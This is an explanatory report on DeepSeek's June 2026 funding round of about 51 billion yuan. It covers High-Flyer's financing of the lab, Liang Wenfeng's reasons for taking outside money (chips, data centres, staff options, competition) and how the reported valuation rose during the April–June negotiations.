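# DeepSeek's first outside funding round, June 2026

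## DeepSeek and the hedge fund that paid for it, 2023 to 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, eastern China. It develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to download and run. Liang Wenfeng, who controls the hedge fund group High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and High-Flyer funded it for almost three years. In June 2026 the company closed its first funding round with outside investors, raising about 51 billion yuan (more than $7 billion), a record for a Chinese AI company. Liang himself supplied about 20 billion yuan of that. The largest outside backers were the internet group Tencent, with about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL, with about 5 billion, according to *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

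Liang grew up in the southern province of Guangdong, where his father taught at a primary school. According to 虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), he took two engineering degrees at Zhejiang University, the second in 2010. He then went into quantitative trading, which uses software to choose which shares to buy and sell based on patterns in market data. He and a fellow student, Xu Jin, started High-Flyer in 2015.

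The fund began buying graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, years before it had a language model to train. *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek* (Baptista) traced two computing clusters through the firm's website and social media posts. The first, with 1,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips, cost 200 million yuan and started work in 2020. The second had about 10,000 A100s, cost 1 billion yuan and was ready a year later. Liang told the reporter 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone and that he bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. One of his business partners recalled hearing the plan for a 10,000-chip cluster with disbelief: "We thought this was only possible from giants like ByteDance and Alibaba" (reprinted in Fortune, 2025).

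In September 2022 the United States banned the export of A100s to China. ChatGPT came out two months later, and by the spring of 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. High-Flyer was the only one of them that was not a large technology company. In May 2023 it announced that a separate organisation, DeepSeek, would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability in all areas.

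DeepSeek's second major model, V2, became well known in China in May 2024 for its low price. The company charged 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) for text that customers entered, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices in response. V3 followed at the end of the year. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers and that came close to the best American systems of the time. DeepSeek's paper on R1 put the cost of training it at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model, as 虎嗅网's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026) notes. Neither sum includes the purchase of the chips, and some rivals doubted the figures. DeepSeek's free chatbot set off a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in late January, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus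 on Chinese innovation*, because such a good, cheap model made investors question how much American companies were spending on computing power.

### High-Flyer's money

Reports on the first round usually say that High-Flyer manages more than 70 billion yuan, returned 56.55 percent in 2025 and makes about 5 billion yuan a year in profit, but these figures are not equally reliable.

The return is the firmest figure. It is an average across High-Flyer's products from PaiPaiWang, a Shenzhen consultancy that tracks Chinese funds. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) rounded it to 56.6 percent, which placed High-Flyer second among Chinese quantitative funds with more than 10 billion yuan. PaiPaiWang can only rank products whose managers share their data, and that pool had shrunk after regulators tightened the disclosure rules. Chinese quantitative funds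 in general also had a very good year, gaining 30.5 percent on average.

High-Flyer's assets are harder to pin down. They passed 100 billion yuan in 2021. In February 2025 a marketing employee put them at just over 20 billion and said such swings were normal (Yicai Global, 2025). Eleven months later Bloomberg reported more than 70 billion. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing, because a 56.6 percent return turns 20 billion into only about 31 billion, and the funds had stopped taking outside money years before. In *从梁文锋到王琛*, 徐 offers a likely reason. Totals for High-Flyer may mix clients' money with the firm's own capital and that of related companies, and people in the industry have long believed the firm's own share to be high. The employee may have been counting only clients' money. By July 2026 some outsiders estimated the total at about 140 billion, based on the share subscriptions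 of High-Flyer's accounts.

The profit figure has the weakest support. The June 2026 article on 虎嗅网 reported the 5 billion yuan as hearsay. It may well come from an estimate that Li Minghong, an investment director at a fund firm in Shanghai, gave Bloomberg in January, which was more than $700 million for 2025, or about 5 billion yuan. Li assumed that High-Flyer charges 1 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of gains. The sum is plausible. If the funds ended the year at 70 billion yuan and no money came in or went out, they began it at about 45 billion and gained 25 billion, and a fifth of that is 5 billion. But Li was estimating revenue, before salaries, computers and tax. On the other hand, if much of the money in the funds belongs to High-Flyer and its owners, they keep the whole gain on that part, not just a fifth. Liang could therefore have had considerably more money than the fee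 estimate suggests, but public information doesn't show whether he did.

The profits of 2025 came too late to pay for V3 or R1. High-Flyer's average return over five years was 114.35 percent, according to the August 2026 article on 虎嗅网. If that figure covers the same products as the 2025 average, the four years before 2025 together returned only about 37 percent. DeepSeek's early budget came from those leaner years and from what High-Flyer had already earned and bought.

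How much High-Flyer spent on DeepSeek is also uncertain. Baptista could not establish the amount in early 2025. The June 2026 article on 虎嗅网 gives an unsourced figure of about 3 billion yuan for the first phase of research, and adds that High-Flyer reportedly put about 70 percent of its yearly income into research and staff. Liang needed little agreement from anyone to spend this money. Company records from early 2025 show that he owned 55 percent of High-Flyer and held 99 percent of its votes, and he also owned about 84 percent of DeepSeek.

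Trading income is an unsteady source of funding for a laboratory. In 2024 High-Flyer gave up its market-neutral funds, which hedge against movements of the whole market, and kept those that try to beat a share index. These funds fall when the index falls. DeepSeek already had its outside funding by July 2026. That month, all nine High-Flyer products on public display lost more than 20 percent, and eight were then down for the year, as 李 (2026) reported in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*.

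### Why Liang did without investors

Liang seldom speaks in public. Before R1's release he had given two interviews about DeepSeek, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, and most of what outsiders know about his reasons comes from them.

Liang was at first open to outside investors. In the first interview, in May 2023, Yu asked where the research money came from. Liang answered that High-Flyer had a sufficient research budget and also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity, which it could redirect if necessary. When Yu objected that just entering the field cost $300 million, Liang said he was also talking to possible funders. The venture capital firms among them wanted a product as soon as possible and a way to sell their stake later, and he concluded that a company that put research first would find it hard to get their money. He said that basic research earns a poor return, and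 that if someone insisted on a commercial reason for DeepSeek, he probably could not find one.

By July 2024 Liang sounded more settled. In the second interview, which ChinaTalk translated and annotated as *Deepseek*, he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said; the problem was the export bans on advanced chips. By then the American rules had cut off the A100 and its more powerful successor, the H100. DeepSeek said it trained V2 and V3 on the H800 and H20, weaker chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Liang also thought that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the leading foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of two from model design and training and another factor of two from the use of data. On that estimate, being unable to buy a chip hurt DeepSeek more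 than it would have hurt an American rival.

This argument is reasonable for a company in DeepSeek's position, though not for most others. More money does not help much if the seller is not allowed to ship the chips. But Liang could make the argument because High-Flyer had spent more than a billion yuan on chips before the ban. A start-up without that stock would have been short of both money and chips. People outside the company disagreed about how tight the constraint was. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but offered no evidence. ChinaTalk cites the analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had a similar number of "Hopper" chips. That family includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100, so Patel's figure does not imply a breach of the export rules.

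Liang also rejected the idea that money produces discoveries. If it did, he told Waves, the big companies would already have a monopoly on innovation. He thought Chinese firms had plenty of capital but lacked confidence and people who knew how to organise talented researchers. These points show that money is not enough, but a laboratory may still need large amounts of it, and Liang had left himself room to change his mind with the words "in the short term".

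### What self-funding allowed

With High-Flyer paying, Liang did not have to explain to an investor why a quarter had passed without commercial progress, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (2026). DeepSeek set no performance targets or deadlines, and people in the industry noticed that its researchers went home soon after 6 p.m. Any of them could use the training cluster without approval. Liang told Waves that the organisation was bottom-up, with people choosing their own problems and management putting resources behind ideas once they looked promising.

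V2's price was low partly because of this way of working. A young researcher had become interested in redesigning attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, and a team spent months getting the new version to work. The new version used 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual design. Most Chinese developers did not attempt such redesigns, because a better foreign design would probably appear within months and they could build on that.

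An ordinary investor would have questioned DeepSeek's policy of free publication first, because customers who can download a model and run it themselves do not have to pay its maker. Liang told Waves, in an interview that ChinaTalk republished, that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that secrecy would give only a temporary lead, and that good researchers like to see others build on their work. He took a similar approach to prices, setting them slightly above cost. Waves called DeepSeek profitable because of V2, but that probably describes only the sale of access to the model, since High-Flyer was still paying for the research.

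The absence of investors only partly explains this. High-Flyer already worked without performance targets, even for its sales staff, and preferred new graduates to experienced people. Liang carried these habits over to DeepSeek, which did not have to defend them to investors because the fund paid for it.

Under this arrangement, nobody knew what a share of DeepSeek was worth. In February 2025, Bloomberg asked seven start-up founders and AI experts to value the company for *DeepSeek Propels Founder Toward Ranks of World's Richest* (2025). Their estimates ranged from about $1 billion to more than $150 billion. Shares without a price are a poor way to reward staff, and this became one of the pressures on Liang in 2026.

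### How a funding round works

A funding round produces such a price. The company sells new shares, and the buyers' money goes to the company rather than to its earlier owners. In a Chinese limited company like DeepSeek, owners' percentages normally match their shares of the registered capital, which the company records with the state, so issuing "new shares" means increasing that capital.

Suppose a company has registered capital of 1 million yuan, all of it in the founder's name. Investors pay the company 25 million yuan for 250,000 yuan of new registered capital. The total registered capital is now 1.25 million yuan, so the investors own 250,000 ÷ 1,250,000, or 20 percent. The founder's stake falls from 100 percent to 80 without the founder selling anything, which is called dilution.

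If 20 percent of the company costs 25 million yuan, the whole company at the same price would cost 25 million ÷ 0.20, or 125 million yuan. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the new money. The pre-money valuation, which excludes it, is 100 million yuan. The 125 million figure applies the price of the newest shares to all the others, and no one has paid that amount.

A company's registered capital is almost no guide to its worth. DeepSeek's was 1 million yuan in 2023 and only about 16.4 million in August 2026, after investors had paid in some 51 billion, according to company records cited in 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026).

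A founder can reduce the dilution by buying some of the new shares. If the founder in the example pays 10 million of the 25 million yuan, the founder receives 100,000 yuan of the new capital and ends up with 88 percent. Three outside investors who pay 5 million yuan each share the other 12 percent.

Those three can own their shares indirectly by putting their 15 million yuan into a limited partnership, which buys the 12 percent and appears in the records as a single owner. One member, the general partner, manages the partnership and votes its shares. The investors are limited partners. Each has a right to any gain on 4 percent of the company but no say in how the partnership votes. If the founder also controls the general partner, the founder casts every vote in the company while owning 88 percent of it.

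The investors may also have to accept a lock-up, a period in which they cannot sell. If new investors come in a year later at a pre-money valuation of 250 million yuan, each 4 percent stake is worth 10 million yuan on paper, twice what its owner paid. But under a five-year lock-up, the owner has to wait another four years to sell, at whatever the price is by then. DoNews reported that most of the outside investors in DeepSeek's first round agreed to a partnership managed by Liang and a five-year lock-up.

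## Why DeepSeek sought outside money in 2026

Two months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang was still turning investors away. *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* (Nover) cited a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that he was reluctant to take money that might change DeepSeek's policy of free, open models. Thirteen months later, *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) said the company was reportedly seeking at least $300 million. DeepSeek did not comment. Most explanations have come from investors, journalists and analysts, who point to computing power, staff or competition, though some think DeepSeek did not need the money.

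The closest thing to an explanation from Liang himself is a transcript, leaked in July, of a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it when *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) described its effects. The transcript is probably mostly genuine. Before the leak, The Low Down's *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round* had published quotations from investors who attended, and the same remarks appear in the transcript. Fan and Li's sources also said that Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments to investors. But a forger could have copied the published quotations, and the text is garbled in places, so its numbers need some caution.

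### Chips and data centres

In early 2025, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered H20s as well. It put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. High-Flyer used the same chips for trading. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's computing power in May 2026 equaled about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of it added in the previous month or two. If that is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 when it trained V4. Either SemiAnalysis overestimated the number of chips or High-Flyer kept a large share of them for itself.

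Liang told the investors that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token, compared with tens of billions in the largest Chinese ones. American developers do not publish these figures, so the 800 billion figure is his guess. He said that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's latest, and that DeepSeek could not afford it even if it spent all the money from the round. He attributed the shortage of computing power to the difficulty of buying chips in China and to lower capital investment by Chinese companies. In 2024 he had told Waves that only the difficulty of buying chips was a problem.

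DeepSeek's job advertisements fit this account. In late April 2026 the company advertised for a senior operations engineer and a senior delivery manager to see data centres through from planning to operation, according to *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (叶, 2026). The jobs were in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The company advertised for a data-centre design engineer in early June, and on 9 June the financial news site Wallstreetcn ran a headline about a gigawatt-scale DeepSeek data centre. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

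The advertisements come from DeepSeek, but the rest of the evidence is second-hand. Someone in the computing rental business told 叶 that DeepSeek still rented most of its capacity, partly in Inner Mongolia. The magazine Caijing quoted a person involved in the deal as saying that DeepSeek had begun to build its own machine rooms. DeepSeek confirmed neither claim. In the transcript, Liang says the company has built all its clusters itself. This seems to contradict the claim about renting, though a company can install its own servers in a rented hall.

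Moving from renting to owning would be a good reason to raise a large sum, because an owner has to pay for buildings, power equipment and chips before using them, while a tenant pays month by month. But the advertisements appeared after news of the fundraising, so they may show how DeepSeek planned to spend the money rather than why it first sought it.

### The move to Huawei

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, wrote that it had "full support" from Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* called V4 the first major frontier model optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the June 2026 article on 虎嗅网, V4's training and everyday use both moved from CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, to Huawei's equivalent,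 CANN, which would mean rewriting almost all of the low-level code.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports a speedup on both Nvidia and Ascend chips for only one component of the model. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its network into "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, which lose time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek wrote a program that handles the experts in waves, so the chips can calculate one wave while the data for the next is on its way. DeepSeek found that, in general use, this method was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong conventional versions. It published only the version for CUDA.

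The move was still incomplete in the summer, and DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for much of its training, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. Liang told investors that nearly all the machines due in the following months were Nvidia's and that Huawei could offer DeepSeek only about 16,000 chips. He expected TileLang, a programming language that makes code less dependent on one maker's chips, to help resolve the software problems within a year, but he thought Huawei's limited production would keep holding DeepSeek back. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how another group had, by July, carried out full post-training (the stage after the main training) of V4 models on a large Huawei Ascend system.

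All this took engineers' time and may lead to large orders for Huawei chips later, but it does not explain why DeepSeek would need billions in the spring of 2026, when Huawei could not supply that many chips.

### Did one V4 training run cost $500 million?

The article on 虎嗅网 also gave a cost for the move, allegedly more than $500 million for a single training run, but named no source. An article on the website Noqta about DeepSeek's original plan to raise $300 million also gave this figure, qualified with "reportedly".

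A rough calculation suggests that V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, is very unlikely to have cost $500 million to train. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly in line with the parameters it uses per token multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion and learned from 33 trillion, so it needed about three times as much computing. V3 cost roughly $6 million to train, so V4-Pro would cost about $18 million at V3's prices. Huawei chips would cost more, but Liang's estimate in the transcript was 50 to 100 percent more for equal performance, which gives $36 million at most. Later training stages and failed attempts would add to this, but they would hardly bring the total to $500 million, about 28 times the $18 million estimate.

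DeepSeek reportedly had a net loss of 935 million yuan in 2025 and 715 million from January to July 2026, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, which relays figures from the American technology news site The Information. Revenue in those seven months was 475 million yuan, about ten times the total for 2025. Adding revenue to losses gives approximate total costs of 980 million yuan in 2025 and 1.19 billion in the seven months, or about $320 million over the nineteen months. A $500 million run is consistent with these figures only if High-Flyer or a related company paid for most of it.

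Tech Buzz China cites an estimate from a person close to DeepSeek that a training run costs only tens of millions of dollars, while the whole laboratory spends $300 million to $500 million a year. The yearly figure is higher than the accounts suggest, perhaps because companies spread the cost of chips over several years in their accounts. The claim that one run costs $500 million may have started as an estimate of a full year's spending.

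V4 probably cost several times as much to train as V3, and far more than the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for R1's additional training. These sums are small compared with the price of the chips. DeepSeek could afford to train V4, but it is unclear whether it could afford a much larger model and the experiments that should come first.

### Staff and the price of an option

From the second half of 2025, competitors hired away several of DeepSeek's better-known researchers. Luo Fuli, who had worked on V2, joined Xiaomi in November 2025. Guo Daya, who had proposed the central algorithm in R1's training, went to ByteDance. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, went to Tencent. Ruan Chong, who had led work on models that handle images, joined the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Wei Haoran, a main author of DeepSeek's text-recognition models, also left. According to Liu,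 competitors offered at least double DeepSeek's pay, and the article on 虎嗅网 mentions packages from tens of millions of yuan to over 100 million for one researcher.

These departures were conspicuous but few. Tech Buzz China counted 391 authors on DeepSeek's 27 technical papers, of whom 25, or 6.4 percent, had left. Two of the 15 people who appeared most often on the papers about V2, V3 and the first model had gone. These counts give everyone equal weight, although losing the person who invented a training method matters more than losing a minor contributor. Still, most of the team remained, and DeepSeek was trying to keep it.

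Liang told investors that the team's stability was more important than money or resources, and that an unstable team was DeepSeek's biggest risk. According to The Low Down, he also required investors, as a condition of investing, not to poach DeepSeek's staff, let other AI companies they had invested in do so, or encourage anyone to leave and start a company.

Keeping people with cash would have been expensive. Guo's package at ByteDance was reportedly worth close to 100 million yuan a year. Paying each of those 15 most frequent authors the same amount would cost 1.5 billion yuan a year, more than DeepSeek's entire costs in 2025.

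The usual alternative is share options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. DeepSeek already had options, but an industry insider told Liu that the company had set their value itself, so a researcher with an offer from ByteDance had little reason to trust it. Options on 0.01 percent of DeepSeek would cover shares worth $100,000 if the company were valued at $1 billion, and $5 million if it were valued at $50 billion. The holder would gain less than that, because the options have an exercise price. Both valuations were within the range that experts had given Bloomberg in 2025. Once outsiders have paid for shares, employees can judge their options by a price that someone other than their employer has accepted.

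Keeping staff is the best-supported reason for holding a funding round at all. Liu's insider gave this reason in April, before the round had grown. In the transcript, Liang says the financing greatly reduced the risk of losing people because staff had received large option grants. The round put a price on those options, but employees still need a buyer or a stock market listing before they can sell. The insider also thought DeepSeek had acted "too late".

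The $300 million mentioned in the first reports would have been enough to put a price on DeepSeek's shares, but the final sum was 51 billion yuan, about 25 times as much.

### Competition and low prices

DeepSeek also had stronger competitors than a year earlier. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 157 million monthly users in August 2025 and had overtaken DeepSeek's, according to 虎嗅网. Around the Chinese New Year of 2026, Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and DeepSeek all passed 100 million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could fund their chatbots from their other businesses, while DeepSeek had only its model sales and High-Flyer.

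Those sales were tiny. If revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was ten times that of all 2025, DeepSeek took in about 47 million yuan, or $7 million, in 2025. Early that year, it had published a calculation in which one day of running its models cost $87,000 and brought in $562,000. That would be $205 million in revenue over a year, far more than it actually took in, though DeepSeek did call the revenue theoretical.

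Zhipu, a Chinese competitor that had already listed in Hong Kong, had revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. That is twice what DeepSeek earned in seven months. Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the same half-year, considerably more than DeepSeek's total costs over those seven months.

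DeepSeek had begun to act more like a business. It started hiring product managers in late 2025, and its employees went out to sell models to companies. But it did not seem desperate for revenue in the spring of 2026. Within days of releasing V4, it took 90 percent off the price of input that its servers had recently processed, and on 22 May, during the funding talks, it made a price cut for V4-Pro permanent. According to Fan and Li, its managers told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercial results.

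The price cuts were reasonable. DeepSeek's gross margin on selling access to its models, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026. DeepSeek lost money because it spent far more on research and its other activities than these sales brought in. V4 is also cheaper to run than its predecessor. With a million tokens of text as input, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computing per new token as V3.2 and a tenth as much working memory.

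Competition is therefore a weaker explanation than staff or chips. New shareholders do not bring in customers by themselves, and Liang seems not to have wanted to raise prices. Low revenue does explain why DeepSeek could not fund a large expansion from its own sales. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang hopes for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. He also says that selling access to the models would be enough to support a listed company if technical progress stopped.

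### Did DeepSeek need the cash?

How large 51 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) looks depends on the comparison.

| Yearly amount | What 51 billion yuan equals |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's costs in 2025, about 1 billion yuan (from figures in The Standard) | about 50 years |
| DeepSeek's total spending, $300–500 million (Tech Buzz China) | 15 to 25 years |
| High-Flyer's reported profit, 5 billion yuan (虎嗅网) | about 10 years |
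| Anthropic's reported computing commitment with SpaceX, $15 billion (Tech Buzz China) | 6 months |
| Capital spending by large US technology companies in 2026, $805 billion (Morgan Stanley's forecast, in 叶) | 3 to 4 days |

The SpaceX deal is only part of what Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spends on computing. The Information counted $517 billion in computing deals that Anthropic made in eleven months, nearly 70 times DeepSeek's round, though commitments of that size presumably cover many years.

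At its old rate of spending, DeepSeek did not need outside investors, because Liang's own 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) would have lasted six to ten years. Tech Buzz China therefore sees the round as mainly strategic, because it strengthened employees' ownership, gave DeepSeek a reserve and let it bring in partners without giving up control. Tencent and CATL could contribute more than money. CATL, for example, could help meet data centres' large power needs.

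The transcript partly supports this view. Liang said that chips were so hard to get that spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an excellent result for the purchasing department. He put in that amount himself, so by his forecast DeepSeek might not spend any of the outsiders' 31 billion until 2027. He was also unsure that money would solve the shortage of good training data. He first blamed the shortage on DeepSeek's limited capital and said that half of its core researchers were labelling data. But when an investor asked whether the new funds would help, he said the bottleneck was time.

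But he also said that he would gladly spend the whole round on Nvidia chips within six months if he could buy them at a reasonable price. He reckoned that a server earns back its cost in about ten months, while money in the bank earns perhaps 2 percent a year. A buyer in that market can't predict when a shipment will turn up, so it needs to have cash ready. High-Flyer's profits were too unsteady to be a good source of that cash. DeepSeek also wants to build data centres and train much larger models, so its old budget doesn't show how much money it needs now. Without investors, it could have carried on but could hardly have expanded on this scale.

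On 26 June, The Information reported, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking, that Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April had changed his mind. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and a jump like that could well have persuaded Liang that DeepSeek needed far more computing power. But it is harder to believe that Mythos prompted the original decision to raise money. News of the fundraising came out on 17 April, so Liang would have had little more than two weeks at most to see Mythos, drop a policy he had held for three years and approach investors. Researchers had already been leaving for months by then. A plan to raise $300 million, no more than a year's spending for DeepSeek, also looks more like a way to price options than a response to Anthropic. Mythos more plausibly explains why Liang wanted so much more by June, although many more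 investors were also trying to get in by then.

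## The negotiations, April to early June 2026

Between mid-April and early May, DeepSeek's reported valuation rose from about $10 billion to at least $45 billion. DeepSeek confirmed none of the reports. Nearly all the details came from unnamed people close to the talks, and some of the best-known figures came from only one or two of them.

The Information first reported the talks on Friday 17 April, citing five sources. Two people gave the figures, at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026). On 22 April The Information reported, citing four sources, that Tencent and Alibaba were both in talks to invest. It had only one source for the new valuation of more than $20 billion.

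Before Liang opened the round to several investors, he talked repeatedly with one large internet company that wanted to be the only investor, according to the June 2026 article on 虎嗅网. The company asked for 20 percent of DeepSeek, and Liang refused. The article does not name the company, but Claw Times, a minor website that relayed Bloomberg's reporting in April, reported that Tencent had proposed a stake of up to 20 percent and that DeepSeek was reluctant to agree. In late April, as the price climbed, Liang increased his direct stake by subscribing to new registered capital.

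### The state fund that was expected to lead

On 6 May, the Financial Times and Reuters named different state funds as the possible lead investor. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms and puts in a large share of the money. Four people told the Financial Times (*DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*) that the Big Fund, China's main state investor in chips, wanted to lead the round. A single source told Reuters (*DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round*, 2026) that the national AI fund was a possible lead investor. The Big Fund is that fund's main financier, which may be why the two were confused.

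The Big Fund would have been an odd choice of investor. Its third phase, which raised $47 billion in 2024, was meant for chip equipment and materials, and the fund had not publicly backed any other Chinese developer of language models. But reports of its involvement continued for weeks. On 19 May, Lazarus (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* as if the state had already invested, which it had not. Wallstreetcn was still reporting in a headline on 28 May that the Big Fund was leading the round at a pre-money valuation of $45 billion.

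Six days later, Reuters' list of investors included the national AI fund but not the Big Fund. Either the Big Fund's talks with DeepSeek had failed, or some of the people talking to reporters had confused the two funds. Confusion is the simpler explanation, but it is less likely with four sources.

### Liang's meeting with investors

Liang brought up his commitment to AGI several times during the four-hour online meeting in May, according to a source quoted in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). He said DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else.

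This account does not depend on the transcript that leaked in July. Jiang's article appeared on 18 June, and Creative Collaboration's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* (2026) notes that Bloomberg had reported much the same message on 22 May. Bloomberg also reported that Liang intended to keep releasing open models.

In the transcript, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and that a company could publish its models and still make money from them, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which cites the state-owned news outlet Yicai. His claim to be interested only in intelligence described his priorities more than the company, which was already selling its models to businesses.

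For an investor this was a warning not to expect quick profits. It does not seem to have lowered the price. On 22 May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) gave the valuation as $45 billion before the new money, the same number that the Financial Times had reported two weeks earlier. The size of the round was now 70 billion yuan, or about $10 billion, with the Big Fund, Alibaba and Tencent as the main participants. (Creative Collaboration took the $10 billion for the valuation, which would have put DeepSeek back at its April price.)

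### The list of 3 June

On 3 June Reuters reported that DeepSeek expected to raise about 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from CATL, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026). Talks with the national AI fund and the internet companies NetEase and JD.com were in their final stages. The investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith were also possible investors. Reuters' sources expected fewer than ten investors and thought the deal would be settled within weeks, though terms could still change. Bloomberg reported the same day that a deal for $7.4 billion was near, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Nears Deal to Raise $7.4 Billion for Open-Source AI* (2026).

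The valuation was now 350 to 400 billion yuan, including the new money. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek set to raise $7 BN in funding* (2026) gives this as $52 billion to $59 billion, while TechNode gives $49 billion to $56 billion. Both report the same yuan range but use different exchange rates.

Between 22 May and 3 June the reported size of the round fell from 70 billion yuan to 50 billion, and the reports stopped mentioning Alibaba and the Big Fund. No source connects these changes. The Low Down writes that investors had fully subscribed a round of 50 billion yuan in May. If so, the 70 billion figure may have been out of date when it appeared, or it may have been a target that Liang decided he did not need to reach.

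### What moved the price

| Date | Reported by | Valuation | Sum sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | The Information | at least $10 billion | at least $300 million |
| 22 April | The Information | more than $20 billion | not given |
| 6 May | Financial Times | about $45 billion | not given |
| 6 May | Reuters | up to $50 billion | $3–4 billion |
| 22 May | TMTPost | $45 billion before the new money | about $10 billion |
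| 3 June | Reuters, in China Economic Review | $52–59 billion with the new money | about $7.4 billion |

DeepSeek's valuation rose fourfold in nineteen days, and nothing in the company's sales explains the increase. Excluding the new money, the June valuation was roughly $45 billion to $52 billion, so it hardly moved after 6 May, while the amount DeepSeek wanted to raise kept changing.

The best-supported explanation for the move to $20 billion is that investors wanted far more shares than DeepSeek had offered. One of The Information's sources attributed the move to strong interest in the first conversations. *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation* (Zhang, 2026) reports that state-owned investment institutions were already describing places in the round as extremely scarce by 20 April. At a $10 billion valuation, $300 million would have bought at most 3 percent of the company,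 a small stake to divide among China's largest technology groups and investment firms.

The opening price was also low. In April an investor told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that DeepSeek was selling at a deep discount to publicly traded model developers, despite its good technology and reputation. Zhipu, one of those developers, was worth $52 billion in early May. Moonshot AI, an unlisted competitor, had raised money in January at a $10 billion valuation, the same as DeepSeek first asked for.

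The Financial Times reported that Liang at first wanted to raise only a nominal sum, to put a value on staff options. If so, he had little reason to start with a high price. A low share price costs a founder little when he sells so few shares, and it benefits employees, whose options become more valuable if the price rises later. This is an inference about his motives, but it is consistent with his starting at a $10 billion valuation and finding buyers at more than twice that within a week.

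Investors were also raising their valuations of other Chinese developers. Lazarus reported that Moonshot was seeking money at a valuation of $18 billion in May, and Jiang put its valuation at $30 billion in June. Zhipu's market value reached $95 billion by mid-June. One potential investor in DeepSeek told the Financial Times that its models were among the best in China at writing code, a field in which Zhipu and Moonshot expected their revenues to keep surging. By this reasoning, DeepSeek could earn much more if Liang chose to try.

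The V4 preview came out on 24 April, between the reports of $20 billion and $45 billion. It probably helped, since investors could judge a current model instead of relying on R1's reputation. The release can't explain the first doubling, which came two days earlier, although people in the industry already knew V4 was coming.

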